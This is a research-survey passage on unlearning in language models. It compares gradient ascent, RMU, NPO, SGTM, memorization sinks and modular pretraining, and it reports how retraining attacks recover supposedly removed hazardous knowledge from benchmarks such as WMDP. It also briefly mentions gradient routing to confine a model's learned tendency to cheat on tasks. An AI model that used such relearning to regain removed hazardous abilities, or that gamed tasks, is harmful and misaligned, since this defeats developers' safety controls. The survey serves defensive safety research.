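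The researchers' own method, SSIUU, penalizes growth in negative influence, which forces unlearning to reduce the positive influences. They tested it on facts about celebrities in a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. After unlearning, each model scored 0% on the forget set. They then retrained each model either on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, testing it on the rest, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

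| Method | Score after 10% of the facts | Score after 30% of the facts | Score after ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Gradient ascent and RMU had clearly hidden most of the facts. The results for SSIUU fit the idea that erasing positive influences prevents recovery, but on this model NPO did nearly as well without SSIUU's penalty. The difference was larger on Qwen 2.5, where retraining on 10% of the facts raised the score to 23.3% after NPO and to 4.8% after SSIUU.

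A single blocked route does not explain everything, because reopening it should restore every fact, and some of TOFU's names never came back. Unlearning may also damage some individual facts, or there may be several routes. MCU may succeed by hiding facts behind changes that are harder for retraining to reverse, rather than by erasing them. Xiao and colleagues tried a stronger attack, retraining the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the facts available to the attacker. With CIR and MCU, the held-out cybersecurity score rose only to 28.7%. This makes it less likely that the facts are easy to reach, but they could still survive in a form that neither attack recovers.

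### Variance is not curvature

The pattern resembles Merullo and colleagues' finding that deleting the flattest directions in a model's weights harms recitation most. In both cases, information specific to individual items seems to lie outside the few most heavily used directions.

But the two studies ranked directions by different quantities. Xiao and colleagues used how much activations vary on the forget set. Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the loss on general text, which K-FAC estimates by multiplying an activation value by a gradient value. A direction with an activation value of 10 and a gradient value of 0.01 has an estimated curvature of 0.1, while one with values of 0.5 and 2 has an estimated curvature of 1. The two measures would therefore rank these directions in opposite orders.

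Xiao and colleagues connect curvature to relearning in their analysis of CIR, an unlearning method that filters directions out of both activations and gradients. If the filtered directions match those with the highest curvature on the retraining data, the remaining changes to the weights lie along flat directions. In a simple model of the loss, the fraction of a change that survives *T* steps of retraining is about exp(−ηλ*T*), where λ is the curvature along that change and η is the step size. Because λ is small along flat directions, retraining reverses these changes slowly.

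How sharply a direction is curved depends on the data used to measure it. A direction can be sharply curved for one held-out fact but flat for the retrained ones, so retraining would not push the weights back along it. This would explain how an edit can remove a fact and still resist relearning. If so, retraining the model on other passages should not restore passages that depended on the directions deleted by the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues did not run this test, but it would be easy to add.

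A related method looks for flat regions of the loss during unlearning, which is meant to make the changes harder for later training to undo. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently. With MLP Breaking and CIR, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 28.5%, better than the 31.6% with MCU, but the method did worse than MCU on biology and on the years of events.

### When nothing comes back

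Low recovery can also have causes other than successful removal. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP as the target, then gave the resulting models a fixed amount of relearning. They had also measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the loss to the model's weights, on hazardous text and on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models fell into three groups.

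| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on hazardous text, little on ordinary text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on ordinary text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The first group regained nothing because it had hardly forgotten anything. The third group had forgotten the material but had also lost much of its general ability, and the relearning was too brief to restore it. Relearning revealed much about hidden knowledge only in the second group. These figures are changes in accuracy across all the forget questions, a looser measure than held-out recovery.

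How much a model relearns after gradient ascent can depend heavily on how strongly the method was applied. Xiao and colleagues stopped it before it had done too much damage to the model's performance on ordinary text, and relearning raised the cybersecurity score from 25.1% to 57.0%, almost exactly its original level. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, gradient ascent made the model's perplexity on ordinary text about a thousand times higher, and relearning recovered almost nothing. Judged by recovery alone, the second model would seem far more successfully unlearned, despite the damage to its general performance.

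## Confining knowledge to chosen weights during training

Ordinary unlearning starts with a finished model, so it has to find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, and any knowledge it misses can return with further training. Developers could avoid this search by choosing before training which weights will hold that knowledge, then deleting those weights afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues wrote facts into chosen weights to test whether unlearning methods target the right weights, but the same idea can also be used to remove knowledge. This is difficult because the text containing the unwanted knowledge also teaches a model much that is worth keeping.

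### Separate neurons for each passage

Ghosal and colleagues found that memorized text is not naturally isolated in an ordinary model, so they tried to isolate it during training. They first divided the neurons in each MLP into a general group and a memorization group. They updated only the memorization neurons on repeated passages and only the general neurons on all other text. The resulting model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model did, partly because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse.

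This second problem arises because both groups are active on all text, though only one group learns from it. Suppose a memorization neuron adds 0.3 to an output that should be 1. The general neurons learn to supply the other 0.7, so removing the memorization neuron leaves an output of 0.7 instead of 1. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

Their solution, memorization sinks, avoids both problems. Some of the neurons in each MLP are active on all text and learn from all of it, including the repeated passages. The rest form a pool of sink neurons. Each passage has an identification number that determines which sink neurons are active when the model trains on it, so a repeated passage uses the same ones every time. In the small-scale experiments, the pool held 30% of the neurons and each passage used 30% of the pool. Each sink neuron is therefore off most of the time, which makes the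 rest of the model less likely to depend on it.

Memorized text builds up in the sinks because they forget more slowly than the shared neurons. An ordinary model learns a repeated passage a little each time, then partly forgets it while training on other text. Suppose each repetition adds 1 to the strength of the memory, and each of the 100 passages in between takes away 0.008 wherever neurons are active. The shared neurons are active for all 100, so they lose 0.8 and keep 0.2. The passage's sink neurons are active for only about 30, so they lose 0.24 and keep 0.76. Once the sinks can reproduce the passage, the error on it is small, and further repetitions barely change the shared neurons.

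Ghosal and colleagues tested this on the same mixture of repeated and unrepeated children's stories they had used to study ordinary models. With the sinks switched off, the model's loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorized them. With its sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The shared neurons had therefore kept what the repeated stories taught the model about predicting new ones.

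They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, plus 5,000 children's stories that were repeated. After ordinary training, the loss on these stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of this gap without harming performance on new text. Part of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had still memorized some of the stories.

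The method requires developers to recognize repeated passages. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but was much less effective at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an adversary could extract the stories with the sinks turned off.

### Facts from one article and facts from many

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave sinks to whole documents instead of repeated passages. They trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and each article's title selected 100 of the sink neurons. Two articles share one or two sink neurons per layer on average. To make the model forget an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own.

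They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions, and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average plausible wrong answer. Without an article's sinks, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in that article. Facts that appeared in several articles were almost unaffected. Some facts from a single article also survived, but a model retrained without the article also knew these, presumably because it could infer them from other articles. NPO and gradient ascent damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as those in the target article.

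The researchers also removed the Harry Potter books. The model resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten training steps.

The sinks separate knowledge by how many sources support it, not by whether it is a fact or a rule. Many articles mention the arbitrary fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so deleting one article's sinks should not remove it. A rule that only one article explains could end up in that article's sinks.

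One drawback is that the model needs an article's sinks to recall facts that appear only in that article. The researchers knew which article each question came from, but a system that answers questions from the public would have to identify the article first.

### Routing updates to chosen weights

A developer who wants to remove a whole subject needs to confine material from many documents to the same place. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Ghosal and colleagues adapted for their first attempt. Each example passes through the whole network as usual. Before the gradients change the weights, a mask multiplies them by 1 where the example may change weights and by 0 elsewhere. Examples labeled as part of the unwanted subject can then change only a designated region, which the developer deletes after training.

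Labels never cover all the relevant material, but a model tends to learn related unlabeled material in the same region as the labeled examples. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the token "California" could affect only one of the many activations passed from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that activation also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers had not routed to it.

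In an effect called absorption, labeled examples create useful features in the designated region, and these features also respond to similar unlabeled examples. Because the features already reduce the error on those examples, the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLPs of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text at least as much as its predictions of hazardous biology text. The researchers repaired most of the general damage with a little training on web text, then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. Its perplexity was still about 20% higher than the original model's on biology text, but only 3% higher on web text. The result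 was nearly the same when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words. But 20% is a modest increase, and the researchers did not test whether the model could still answer questions about viruses.

### Removing Spanish and removing biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It treats training examples in three ways:

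- Examples labeled as unwanted pass through the whole model but change only the designated weights.
- Examples labeled as safe pass through the model with the designated weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabeled examples pass through the whole model and can change any weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero. The treatment of safe examples during training addresses co-adaptation because it trains the remaining weights to work without the designated ones.

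Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. The model's English was slightly worse, about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training on filtered data.

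They also measured leakage, which is how much the remaining weights learn from unlabeled Spanish. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more.

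In the second test, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, and compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, but articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain some biology. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject. A high number is desirable only for biology, because the model is meant to keep its knowledge of the other subjects.

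| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It kept more knowledge of related subjects than the stricter filter did, but much less than the weaker filter did. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on other subjects because they trained on more text about those subjects with the same amount of computation.

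The original form of gradient routing was much less efficient. Its final model performed about as well on both biology and other subjects as the model trained without biology articles did after a fifth of its training. This supports Ghosal and colleagues' complaint that strict masking slows learning.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on a mix of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

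| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |

After SGTM, a model took about as long to relearn biology as a model that had seen little biology took to learn it. Part of this resistance to relearning came from SGTM's slightly worse general performance. When the researchers compared models that were equally good on general subjects, the SGTM model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model trained without biology articles, which suggests that some biology knowledge had survived and was easy to recover. They did not report a relearning test for Spanish.

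SGTM removed both Spanish and biology, but the two tests can't show whether rules are harder to confine than facts. Spanish doesn't test rules alone, because its grammar is largely regular but its vocabulary is mostly arbitrary, as are many of the facts in biology articles. Spanish also made up about 60% of the tokens in the first test, and the English stories did little to help the model learn it. Biology was a small share of the second dataset, and related articles helped the model learn it somewhat.

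### Separate modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on models with 50 million to five billion weights. They added four small modules to each MLP, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the model only half the time. A developer can later leave out any combination of modules, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. A hospital might get a version with the virology module, and the public a version without it.

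At every size, removing modules had much the same effect as leaving the corresponding text out of training. Retraining on about half a million tokens mostly undid post-hoc unlearning in an 800-million-weight model, whereas the modular model resisted retraining almost as well as models trained without the text. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once and measured only how well the models predicted text. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

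When every document had a label, routing worked about as well as a simpler method, which trained the core without the four subjects and then taught each subject to a small adapter. Routing had a clear advantage when half of the labels were missing. In that test, the modular model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The figure was 85% for both the filtered model and the adapters, which had learned the subjects from unlabeled text. Absorption would explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues did not test this directly.

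A smaller model also showed signs of co-adaptation. If a module was always active while the core trained on general text, the core did much worse when run without any modules. Activating the module only some of the time prevented this.

Routing works best when it starts early in training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to add it to a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative MLPs, or experts. The researchers added new experts, routed hazardous text to them, and then deleted them. The model still answered 68.4% of WMDP questions correctly because its original experts had already learned the material. Moving that knowledge out of the original experts required additional training methods.

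Developers of existing models may find it easier to confine knowledge that the models have not yet learned. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined a newly learned tendency to cheat on tasks, in models with up to 32 billion weights.

### Leaving the data out or training a new model

Leaving unwanted text out of the training data is the most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model. The main difficulty is finding all of it. Shilov and colleagues discuss a filter for hazardous biology from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. A filtered model also can't give trusted users the missing knowledge, so a developer who wants several versions has to train each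 one separately.

Distillation can instead build on ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The two-item network used to explain relearning illustrates why this could help. After the shared weight is set to zero, the network answers 0 for both items, but item B's own weight is still −1. Training a new network to copy those zeros gives it no information about the −1. However, a new model would learn anything the unlearned model still reveals, such as a name that it gives only when a prompt supplies the start of the sentence. Training the new model also takes far more computation than unlearning alone.

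None of these methods prevents a model from using information in its prompt, such as a virology manual that someone pastes in. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models have this weakness and expect SGTM to share it. A model that can read and reason about ordinary biology can probably use much of the manual, even if its weights contain none of the facts.

### Rules that other text also teaches

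Reading and reasoning skills are hard to confine because almost all text teaches them. Roland and colleagues showed this in a test using short children's stories sorted by topic. They removed topics such as alien encounters, then retrained the model on a few stories about those topics. Each score is again how far through training an ordinary model was when it performed as well as the retrained one.

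| Method | Topics kept in the core | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 94% | 77% | 86% |
| Filtering | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Unlearning after training | 96% | 84% | 98% |

The filtered models had never read a story about the removed topics, yet they scored 78% on them. To predict a story about aliens, a small model mostly needs grammar, common words and the usual course of a children's story. It can learn all of these from other topics, so neither filtering the data nor deleting a module can remove them. In the experiments with real subjects, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with model size. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain relatively more from subject-specific knowledge.

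Confinement also lowers the core's score on its own topics. When text on a removed topic never updated the core, the score was 90% on the core's own topics and 69% on removed topics. When such text always updated the core, the scores were 97% and 89%. The core gets better at general language by learning from every topic, but it also learns more about the topics the developer wants to remove.

SGTM's treatment of safe examples shows why a widely used rule is especially hard to confine. Suppose a developer labels sentences containing *walked* and *jumped* to confine the regular past tense. If the safe examples contain *played* and *opened*, the model has to predict those words with the designated weights switched off, so the other weights learn to add *-ed*. Deleting the designated weights would then leave the rule in place. To confine it, the developer would have to keep regular past tenses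 out of the safe examples, and the final model would have trouble with the past tense in every subject. A birth date that appears in one document can be kept out of the safe examples without such widespread damage.

Hazardous abilities may lie between these cases. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology. Removing only text about weapons from the training data might leave a model able to work out the rest, while removing everything relevant would make it useless for biology. They suggest that routing could confine a narrower set of abilities than filtering can remove, but accept that deleting an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.
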